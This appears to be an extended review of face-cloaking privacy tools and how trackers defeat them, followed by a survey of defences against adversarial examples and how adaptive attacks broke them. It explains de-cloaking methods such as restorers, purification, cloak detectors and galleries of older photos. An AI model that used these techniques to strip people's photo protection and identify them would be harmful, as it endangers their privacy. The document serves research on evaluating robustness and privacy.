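A tracker can also train a detector on photos cloaked by the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues took a small network that could already recognise everyday objects and trained it to tell cloaked photos from clean ones, using photos of 25 people. They tested it on equal numbers of cloaked and clean photos of 20 other people. In the table, precision is the share of flagged photos that were cloaked, and recall is the share of cloaked photos that were flagged.

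| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 1.0 | Fawkes 1.0, high mode | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Fawkes 1.0, low mode | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| LowKey | LowKey | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LowKey | Fawkes 1.0, high mode | 100% | 43.9% |

Choosing a weaker mode of Fawkes hardly helps the user escape detection. The detector trained only on Fawkes photos also worked almost perfectly on LowKey, but the one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes photos. This may be easy to fix, because the LowKey detector scores a random Fawkes photo higher than a random clean one about 98% of the time. Its cut-off is too strict for Fawkes, and a tracker with a few examples could lower it.

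The detection tests by Shan and colleagues examined embeddings, and users could evade them by adjusting the cloak. This detector examines pixels, and users would need a different tool to evade it in the same way. However, the test of this detector used aligned faces of a fixed size, so it is less informative about photos that a website has resized and compressed.

The high precision also depends on half of the test photos being cloaked. A precision and recall of 99.8% imply that the detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of clean photos. If a tracker scraped a million photos, 1,000 of them cloaked, the detector would flag 998 of the cloaked photos and about 2,000 clean ones. Only about a third of the flagged photos would be cloaked.

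Whether false alarms matter depends on what the tracker does with flagged photos. If it discards them and relies on clean ones, it loses one usable picture per false alarm, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues rightly consider a small loss. They also warn that police might single out people who try to protect themselves. At these rates, most people singled out over one flagged photo would not have cloaked it, though several flagged photos of the same person would be stronger evidence.

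Detecting a cloak does not identify the person in the photo. If Alice has cloaked every photo the tracker holds of her, discarding them would leave the tracker with no photos of her. So it needs a recogniser that works on cloaked photos, and it can use the detector to decide when to use that recogniser.

### Combining an accurate recogniser with a robust one

A recogniser retrained to resist cloaks may be slightly worse at recognising everyone else, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues proposed pairing it with a more accurate one. In the automatic version, the system uses the robust recogniser only if the accurate one finds no close match. Suppose the tracker accepts only matches closer than 1.5. On the accurate recogniser's map, Alice's new photo is 7.5 away from her cloaked photo and 2.1 away from Bob's, so neither matches. The system then runs the robust recogniser, which puts her cloaked photo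 0.7 away from the new one, and returns "Alice". This would fail if somebody else's photo were within 1.5 of Alice's new photo on the first map, because the system would return that person's name without trying the robust recogniser.

Fewer than 2% of ordinary photos go through both recognisers, so overall accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points even if the robust recogniser got all of these wrong. In the experiments, the combined system matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on ordinary photos and still recognised most cloaked users, whether the robust recogniser was the retrained extractor or the adapted CLIP.

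The version for human operators shows the top name from each recogniser. Adding MagFace's second-ranked name to its first raises the share of probes with the right name on the list only from 96.6% to 96.8%. Adding the robust recogniser's top name instead raises it much more, because the two recognisers make different mistakes. A tracker might therefore want a second recogniser even if nobody used cloaks. The main drawbacks are the extra computing time and a second embedding for every gallery photo.

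### Cleaning a photo before matching

A tracker can try to remove the cloak from the photo instead of changing the recogniser. This works with any recogniser, including one the tracker has bought and cannot retrain. Older methods such as blurring and compression remove fine detail regardless of what a face should look like. Generative models can do better because they have learned what unaltered pictures look like.

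A common method, diffusion purification, first adds random noise to the photo:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε.

Here x is the cloaked photo, ε is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photo remains. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a cloak has moved one pixel by 8 of the usual 255 steps, or about 0.06. With a = 0.9, the noise is typically 0.32, five times the cloak's change. A network trained on clean pictures then removes the noise in small steps and fills in plausible detail. The shape of the face spans many pixels and mostly survives, while the cloak's faint pattern tends to disappear. But if the tracker adds too much noise, the details that identify Alice disappear too, and the network may draw somebody else.

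Diffusion purification is a general method that needs no examples of the cloak. A *restorer* is a network that learns to turn cloaked photos back into clean ones. It can learn from separate collections of cloaked and clean photos, or from the same matched pairs that a tracker would use to retrain an extractor. With pairs, its training target is the original of each cloaked photo.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the ARFP cloak, compared all three approaches on the face collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table shows the protection rate that remained after cleaning:

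| Cloak | Diffusion purification | Restorer without matched pairs | Restorer trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

The recognisers in the study fail on 3% to 17% of unprotected faces, so a protection rate of 10% for Fawkes may mean that the restorer left no protection. However, the comparison gives no rate for Fawkes before cleaning, so some of Fawkes's weakness may predate the cleaning.

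Chameleon kept a protection rate of 70% against the general purifier but only 22% against a restorer trained on matched pairs. Tests against the general purifier alone would have made it look fairly robust.

Purification also weakens tools that protect photos from other kinds of AI. *DP^2-VL* (2026) protects private photos from people who use them to train vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. JPEG compression left part of its protection intact, while diffusion purification weakened it noticeably. Stronger purification weakened it only a little more. For tools that protect pictures from image generators, *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports that generative purification removed most of the protection of every method tested.

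### How recent face-protection papers test cleaning

Most recent papers on protecting faces use milder tests than cleaning by a restorer trained on the cloak. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to produce the protected photo. The model's denoising steps tend to remove the changes meant to mislead a recogniser, and the team found a way to preserve more of them. The "purification" in the title is this denoising, not cleaning by a tracker.

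They simulated what they call adaptive adversaries by blurring the finished photos in four ways. Protection fell by at most 3.7 percentage points, from 91.6% to 87.9% on one recogniser. They did not test a separate purifier or a retrained recogniser. Yahn and colleagues also tested FaceCloak only against ordinary image processing, as did Wang and colleagues with Protego, although the Protego team describes its opponent as an "adaptive privacy intruder". An opponent could apply any of this processing without knowing which tool had produced the photo.

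*AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest range of tests. It protects animated 3D models of people's heads, not photographs, by changing the colours of the small elements that make up each model. The tests apply 49 kinds of processing to the rendered pictures, including standard denoising, simulated social-media compression and two generative networks used to repair or enlarge faces. Without protection, the recognisers matched all 60 heads to the right person. With the stronger version of AEGIS, they matched an average of 0.44% after processing, at most 3.3% after any one kind, and none after either generative network.

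Wolkiewicz and colleagues recommend a subtler version that makes smaller changes to the skin and looks more natural. It was less robust, with an average match rate of 4.8%. The rate rose to 11.7% after cleaning with one of the generative networks and to 15% after several cleaning steps in sequence. They attribute the lower robustness to the smaller changes, which leave less to survive the cleaning. This is a problem for any cloak meant for pictures people care about.

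Both versions kept most of their protection, but the generative networks had been built to repair ordinary damage such as blur, and had not been trained on pictures protected by AEGIS. Chameleon lost far more protection to a restorer trained on Chameleon's output than to a general purifier, so these results are weak evidence of how AEGIS would fare against a tracker who trained a restorer on AEGIS pictures.

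### Training a cloak to resist restoration

ARFP is a direct reply to this threat. Its designers put a simulated restorer into the training of the cloak. A network produces the cloaked photo

z = x + α · Δ(x, k, m),

where x is the original, k is the user's secret key of 256 bits, m is a random number that helps to reveal later tampering, and α sets the strength of the change. The restorer A tries to reconstruct x from z without the key. Training alternates between the two networks. First the restorer learns to make A(z) as close as possible to x. Then the cloaking network changes so that the current restorer does badly, while the cloaked photo still misleads a recogniser. A third network, which does receive the key, learns to recover the original for the user.

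This applies the idea of adversarial training to the cloak. The cloak meets an opponent that adapts during training, as it will in use. The secret key also makes ARFP a partial test of the proposal, discussed earlier, that randomness unique to each user could stop a tracker from learning to undo a public tool. Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured protection before and after an attack by a restorer trained on matched pairs:

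| Version of ARFP | Before restoration | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key, no simulated restorer | 93.8% | 24.5% |
| Simulated restorer, no secret key | 94.1% | 41.2% |
| Both | 95.9% | 91.2% |

All three versions seemed about equally good before the attack. A secret key alone hardly helped, leaving ARFP about as vulnerable as Chameleon. The key helped much only when the cloaking network had also learned to resist a restorer. This is the best evidence so far that a cloak can withstand an opponent who has studied the tool that made it, and it suggests designers can gain a lot by including such an opponent in training.

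But the cloak's designers ran this test themselves and chose the restorers. The simulated restorer is designed to reproduce the original pixels, while a tracker needs only an embedding close enough to that of Alice's real face. The team did not test a tracker that trains a restorer to recover such an embedding, or one that retrains the extractor on ARFP photos. A demanding test would also train the restorer on photos cloaked under many different keys, which a tracker could produce once it had the cloaking tool.

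Zhang and colleagues showed that their recovery network fails if even one bit of the key is wrong. This prevents people without the key from using the official recovery network, but it does not show whether a tracker could train its own. They acknowledge that their results do not prove security or irreversibility.

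## Does imperfect cloaking still help the user?

Even if later recognisers defeat a cloak, it might still help the user by making recognition take more effort in the meantime, or by protecting them during the months when they most need it. Ben Zhao took roughly this view when his team released Fawkes. He told UChicago CS in August 2020 that he expected "short term countermeasures", but that such tools would keep "a significant role" in the long run.

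Zhao said this a year before Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their critique. The survey he wrote with Wenger, Shan and Haitao Zheng, first released in 2021 and published in 2023, is more cautious. Wenger and colleagues judged tools on five properties, including whether their protection lasts as recognisers improve and whether they help people who already have clean photos online. On lasting protection, they concluded, "No current system provides strong protection against ever-evolving FR systems". They still considered corrupting the tracker's reference photos, as Fawkes does, a promising approach, but noted that existing tools fail to corrupt all of a person's pictures.

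### Raising the tracker's costs

Zhao's argument that widespread cloaking would make recognition more expensive depends on who has to do the extra work and how often. Users must spend computing time on every photo and accept visible changes to it. A tracker that trains on matched pairs only has to do so once for each cloaking tool, however many people use it, and this training takes little computation compared with building an extractor.

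Suppose that defeating a tool costs a tracker $10,000 and that recognising one more person is worth 10 cents to it. The tracker then has no reason to respond until about 100,000 people in its database use the tool. Until then, the cloak keeps working because few people use it. If it were adopted as widely as Zhao hoped, the tracker would pay the $10,000 once and every user would lose protection. A cloak that took fresh effort to defeat for each user would change this calculation, but making one requires solving the open problem of secret randomness. Even then, a tracker could avoid the extra cost of defeating either kind of cloak by waiting.

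Robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary photos, but pairing a robust recogniser with a more accurate one avoids most of that loss. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), who proposed in *FoggySight* a way for users to protect one another, expected the loss to be a more lasting obstacle and thought it unlikely that anyone would use robust networks for large-scale face search.

### Protection for a limited time

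The value of temporary protection depends on when the tracker needs an answer. Suppose a stranger photographs Alice in a café and looks her up. If the search fails, he may never try again, so a cloak that works for a year protects her against a year of such encounters. But police who film a demonstration can save the footage and repeat the search after upgrading their system, so if Alice's cloak fails two years later, it has only delayed her identification.

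That delay may still be worth having. But Alice can't tell whether her protection ever began or when it ended, so she can't plan around it as she could around a password that expires on a known date.

### When some photos are uncloaked

Even temporary protection requires the tracker to have few or no uncloaked photos of the user. The Fawkes paper tested a classifier trained on a mix of cloaked and uncloaked photos, and protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were uncloaked.

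This result conflicts with the team's advice at the time. Shan told UChicago CS that Fawkes works when a person's cloaked photos outnumber the uncloaked ones, and suggested that people with many old pictures online post more photos of themselves, all cloaked. By the team's own measurements, a simple majority is not nearly enough. A classifier can learn to link the name "Alice" to two separate regions, one around her false position and one around her real face, and it then recognises her in a new photo because the photo falls in the second region.

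Cloaking fails even more easily against nearest-neighbour matching, where one uncloaked photo can be enough to identify the user. In the two-number example, suppose the gallery holds ten cloaked photos of Alice at (8, 0), Bob's photo at (2, 2) and one old, uncloaked photo of Alice at (0, 0). Her new photo is again at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.7 from the uncloaked photo, 2.1 from Bob's and 7.5 from the cloaked ones, so the recogniser returns "Alice". Another thousand cloaked photos at (8, 0) would not change this, because the rule considers only the closest photo.

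Experimental results match the example. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one uncloaked photo can greatly reduce a user's protection, even when all the others are cloaked. Evtimov and colleagues tested simple cloaks that push each photo's embedding away from its original position. When users could cloak every gallery photo, the right person appeared among the 100 closest matches in only about 10% of searches. That rate rose sharply when users could cloak only 75% of their gallery photos.

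Most people can't meet this condition. Friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too, and the person shown may not know the pictures exist. Wenger and colleagues mention someone whom Clearview identified from a single reference picture that showed the person's faint reflection in a mirror. They think online platforms are better placed than individuals to apply protection, because a platform can alter every photo of a person, whoever uploaded it.

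### Decoy accounts

A user who can't remove a clean photo can try to surround it with photos that carry other names. The Fawkes paper proposes that Alice open a second account under a false identity, say "Carol", and fill it with pictures of a consenting friend or a computer-generated face. The software alters these pictures so that their embeddings lie near those of Alice's real face. If one of them lands at (0.4, 0.4), it is 0.14 from her new photo, while her clean photo is 0.7 away, so the recogniser returns "Carol".

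In the team's tests on classifiers, a decoy account kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's own photos were uncloaked. But the team computed those decoys on the tracker's own extractor. When they computed them on four candidate extractors together, one of which the tracker was using, average protection was lower but still above 65%. The method also depends on the tracker not discovering that the user controls both accounts.

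### Group cloaking

*FoggySight* turns this idea into a community scheme. Volunteers alter photos of themselves so that a recogniser places them near Alice, then post them under their own names. A search for Alice should then return many volunteers and few or none of her clean photos. For a volunteer's photo x, the software looks for the change δ that solves

minimise D(f(x + δ), v), with no pixel changing by more than ε,

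where f is the extractor, D is the distance between embeddings and v is a chosen point near Alice's real face.

How well the decoys work depends on the choice of v. When all the volunteers aimed at the same photo of the protected person, that person was still the closest match in 80–90% of searches, because the decoys clustered around one photo and left the others exposed. When each volunteer aimed at a randomly chosen photo of the person, the figure dropped to about 20%. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings did somewhat worse on the top match but needed the fewest decoys to reduce the person's share of the 50 closest matches.

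Evtimov and colleagues report that two to four decoys per clean photo gave meaningful protection if the volunteers had the tracker's extractor. But they also say that at least five are needed to make more than half of searches rank someone else first. They did not have the extractor for Microsoft's Azure, where identification fell below 10% only with 36 decoys per clean photo and pixel changes over twelve times as large as those they used with full access.

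At that ratio, someone with 50 clean photos online needs 1,800 decoys. If everyone in the scheme has 50 clean photos and expects the same protection, each participant has to post an average of 1,800 heavily altered pictures. All these results come from 19 people with 50 gallery photos each, so they are weak evidence about a search among millions.

Volunteers also take a risk. If Bob supplies most of Alice's decoys, a search for Alice will return Bob, who may then suffer whatever the searcher intended for her. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want the decoys spread evenly over many volunteers, so that the results don't point to any one person. Ordinary cloaks can cause similar harm to people who never volunteered. Wenger and colleagues ask what happens if a cloak user commits a crime and the police arrest someone else because the system misidentified the user. They say the social effects of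 such errors need urgent study.

Evtimov and colleagues think the scheme can give people "plausible deniability" about who appears in a picture. They call it "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found, and recommend that those people stay out of the database altogether.

### Photos from before cloaking

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out a simple way around both decoy accounts and group cloaking. The tracker can limit its gallery to photos that people posted before the first cloaking tools came out, and match new faces against those. That gallery contains no cloaks or decoys, so the tracker doesn't need a better recogniser or a way to detect altered photos. Even a cloak that fooled every future recogniser would not prevent this.

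Fawkes appeared in July 2020, so the newest of these photos are now more than six years old. A recogniser can still match an adult's face over ten years, according to a study cited by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, so those photos are still recent enough to use. Users can't add backdated decoys to a copy that the tracker saved at the time.

The method misses people who had no public photos in 2020, and it probably works less well for those who were children then. Someone who is 20 now was about 14 when Fawkes came out. A tracker that used only old photos would miss many younger people, but it could search those photos first and turn to the full database when it found no close match. Cloaking therefore offers the most to people who are only now starting to post pictures of themselves, provided that friends and family haven't already posted uncloaked ones.

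### The false-security objection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaking tools can harm their users. Some privacy-conscious people who would never have put their photos online may now do so because they trust a cloak. Once the tracker can recognise them in those photos, they have less privacy than if the tool had never existed. For people who would have posted their photos anyway, a failed cloak only wastes effort and alters the photos.

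Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many users would have posted anyway. Suppose a tracker can identify 90% of people with clean photos online, 60% of those with only cloaked photos and none of those with no photos. Using the cloak lowers the risk by 30 percentage points for someone who would have posted anyway, but raises it by 60 for someone who posts only because of the cloak. With these invented figures, the tool reduces the average risk only if more than two thirds of its users would have posted anyway. If the tracker later defeats the cloak, the first group no longer benefits and the second group's added risk rises to 90 points. The cloak makes little difference for people whose clean photos are already in the database.

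Nobody seems to have measured what share of people post more photos because they trust a cloak, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues give no data on it. Wenger and colleagues know of only one study on what people want from tools against face recognition, and it looked at how much visible change they would accept in their photos. A researcher could compare how often people post before and after they install a tool, or offer the tool to a random half of a group and count the photos each half makes public.

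Until someone does this, the objection is plausible but the size of the harm is unknown. The way people have promoted Fawkes makes the objection more credible. The project's website advertised Fawkes as completely effective, and Shan advised people to post more cloaked photos, which is the behaviour that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about. In 2026, BGR still told readers that a system comparing their cloaked pictures with photos it had trained on "won't recognize you". Developers could reduce the harm by telling people that a cloak may fail without their knowing and that anyone in serious danger should not post photos at all.

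### Are real trackers adapting?

The case for imperfect cloaks is stronger if trackers don't respond to them. The closest thing to a documented response is an unexplained change to Microsoft's Azure in early 2021, which the Fawkes team countered with an update. According to NDTV, Wenger called this "another cat-and-mouse arms race". That description fits photos that users had yet to post, but not those already in a tracker's database.

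Wenger and colleagues later acknowledged that developers of protective tools don't know whether or how recognition systems are adapting to those tools. Operators rarely explain what they train on, and outsiders can't freely test a service that is sold only to police. Researchers could learn something by submitting the same cloaked photos to open commercial services every few months. A sudden drop in protection would show that a service had changed, but not whether the company had trained on cloaks or installed a better extractor, though the user would be less protected either way.

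The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that trackers have ignored cloaks. It would also be expected if cloak users were too few to matter to trackers, and in that case their protection depends on their numbers staying small.

### Face-search databases and the law

Wenger and colleagues put the collections of Clearview and PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public, at over 3 billion images each. Clearview's has since grown to tens of billions. At the ratio that worked on Azure, protecting everyone in a database of 30 billion clean photos would take more than a trillion decoys. Wenger and colleagues cite a figure of 1.8 billion photos uploaded to online platforms each day, so every photo uploaded for about 600 days would have to be a decoy.

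Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead of cloaks. The European Union has gone furthest in legislating. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

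In the UK, the dispute has been about whether data-protection law applies to a foreign company. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a lower tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview served only foreign government agencies. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the law does cover Clearview's processing and sent the case back. In the United States, legal protection depends largely on the state. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, and lets individuals sue. In 2025, a federal court approved a settlement with Clearview that gives people whose photos it scraped a claim to the value of a 23% stake in the company, so their compensation depends on the company's success.

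A regulator can order a company to delete clean photos it has already collected, which gives law a clear advantage over a cloak. The order is of little use if the company refuses to comply and has no staff or assets in the country. Law could also make cloaking more effective. Evtimov and colleagues suggest requiring face-search companies to publish their extractors, since volunteers who had the tracker's extractor needed far fewer decoys and much smaller changes. But the company could later replace the published extractor, and the old decoys would then have to work on the new one.

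Regulators will also struggle to reach small trackers. Wenger and colleagues note that almost anyone with a powerful laptop and a collection of images can build a face recogniser. A stalker who does this with a free, older extractor is unlikely to train it on cloaked photos, and LowKey worked well on several such extractors in the 2021 tests. An imperfect cloak may therefore help against this stalker, as long as they don't also find an uncloaked photo of the user.

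## The record of defences against adversarial examples

A recogniser that resists cloaks is a special case of a model defended against adversarial examples. Researchers have tried for more than ten years to build image classifiers that adversarial examples cannot fool, but many published defences failed when tested by someone who knew how they worked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

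In these tests, the attacker alters the picture submitted to the model, so they act after the defender has settled on a design. Most tests are *white-box*, meaning the attacker can inspect the whole model, including its weights. The attacker must keep the change small. For small colour photographs, a common limit is a change of 8 in each pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

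Researchers report a model's *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that it still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, this would be the share of pictures for which no permitted change causes an error. An experiment can only count the pictures for which one particular attack failed to find such a change, so

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered pictures correctly, and a damaging change exists for 60 of them. Its true robust accuracy is 40%. If an attack finds one for only 10 pictures, the measured robust accuracy is 90%. A researcher who sees only the 90% cannot tell whether the defence is good or the attack is bad.

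### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples, because classifying them correctly had proved difficult. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that there was a detector. The second knew how the defender had trained the detector but did not have the trained version. The third knew everything about it, including its parameters.

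Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. One had caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. When the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

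Some detectors relied on quirks of the test data. One used a statistical difference between natural and altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the images' borders, which are almost always blank originally but not after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object.

The strongest detector ran each picture through the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then searched for changes that fooled many versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and this worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

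### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks on image models follow the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the model's error. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails even when damaging changes exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this problem *obfuscated gradients* when the design of the defence causes it. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as white-box robust without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

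Some defences remove the gradient by turning smooth values into steps. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues treated the steps as a smooth ramp to calculate a gradient, but kept the real encoding when they ran the model. The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone, and this attack reduced it to 0%. For the encoding combined with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

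Randomness can also hide the gradient. One defence resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one version did not reliably work for the next. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions and reduced accuracy to 0%.

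Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large when they pass through a very long chain of calculations. PixelDefend, an early purifier, had this effect because it used a generative network to rebuild each picture before classification. A purified picture looks almost the same as the original, so an attacker can calculate the gradient as though the purifier left the picture unchanged. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

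Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed for such reasons. One is that an attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many small steps. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A third is that an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails, even though they could replace it altogether.

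### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem by attacking thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. They circumvented all thirteen.

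They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. But they did not choose them based on whether the attacks worked. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had made the attack optimise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have produced an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Complicated defences often depended on one or two parts, so they could concentrate on those. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

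### A standard minimum test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a tool that automates part of the work of testing defences. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradient and shorten their steps when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

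In tests on 49 models that always give the same answer to the same picture, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The remaining model differed from its reported figure by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack that needed much more computation than AutoAttack. AutoAttack also found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine tests on randomised defences.

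One of the 49 models shows why it helps to combine attacks. Its accuracy was 81% on unaltered pictures and 80% under the first gradient attack, but only 41% under the second. The first attack tries to increase the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the model is so confident that the computer rounds p to 1, the gradient of this loss is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The second attack uses a ratio of the model's scores, which gives it a direction however confident the model is.

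Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, so their work is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion. Failing the test shows that a defence is weak, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that follows the same reasoning, tests models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from external adaptive attacks, so that designers gain less by tuning a defence to the standard test.

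### Adversarial training and its costs

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not push below their designers' claimed robustness were both forms of adversarial training. In the standard form, the software searches for the permitted changes to each picture that most increase the network's loss, then trains the network to reduce its loss on the changed pictures. It has to repeat the search throughout training because the network keeps changing. Training on a single set of altered pictures is enough against a fixed cloak, but not against an attacker who can choose new changes after the network is trained.

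The repeated search is expensive. If it takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The network also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's catalogue, comparing nearly all of them with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The averages were:

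| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

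CIFAR-100 has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten. The comparison is approximate because Bunzel found published figures for the exact designs of only about half the models. When he used only those models, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points.

Papers on robust models usually don't report how accurate the same network would have been on ordinary pictures without adversarial training. A paper may give an accuracy of 84%, for example, but readers can't tell from that figure how much accuracy was lost. As Bunzel points out, a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection but reject a loss of ten.

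Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness to changes that are small by another measure, such as the total distance between the original and altered pictures.

### Randomised smoothing and what it certifies

Even if an adversarially trained network does well in tests, somebody may find a better attack. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, provides a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a picture. The software adds different random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

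Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the leading answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the leading answer stays the same for every change smaller than the *certified radius*

R = (σ/2) · [ z(p_A) − z(p_B) ],

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The radius is a straight-line distance between two pictures, with every pixel value as a coordinate.

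Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network gives the leading answer to 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up to the other 10%. Then z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. No change smaller than 0.32 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee distinguishes smoothing from the randomised defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, whose designers had shown only that certain attacks failed.

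The guarantee covers only small changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8 steps out of 255 produces a distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than five times the radius of 0.32. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by only about 1.5 steps. More noise would increase the radius if p_A stayed the same, but it also hides detail, so the network gives the leading answer less often.

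The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which can still be wrong. It does not cover changes that look minor to people but change many pixel values a lot, such as a slight rotation. Because the software estimates p_A from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training against large changes on CIFAR-10.

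### Where image models stand now

Models have slowly improved on the standard CIFAR-10 test. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 44% under AutoAttack, and the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation scored 60%. The most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison scores 75.3%, so it misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. The comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, so it does not show any later progress.

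When nobody is attacking it, the same model classifies 93.6% of pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. A hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary classifier's accuracy, at 4.3 percentage points below.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component for adversarially trained networks that strengthens some of their internal signals and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, it improved one small network's score on a combined measure of several attacks by about 5%, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The study still treats AutoAttack as the most widely trusted test, six years after its release.

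### Can AI agents test defences?

If each defence needs its own attack, the number of experts limits how many defences anyone can check. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures whether AI agents can do this work. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched over 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences against adversarial examples with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 working versions from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

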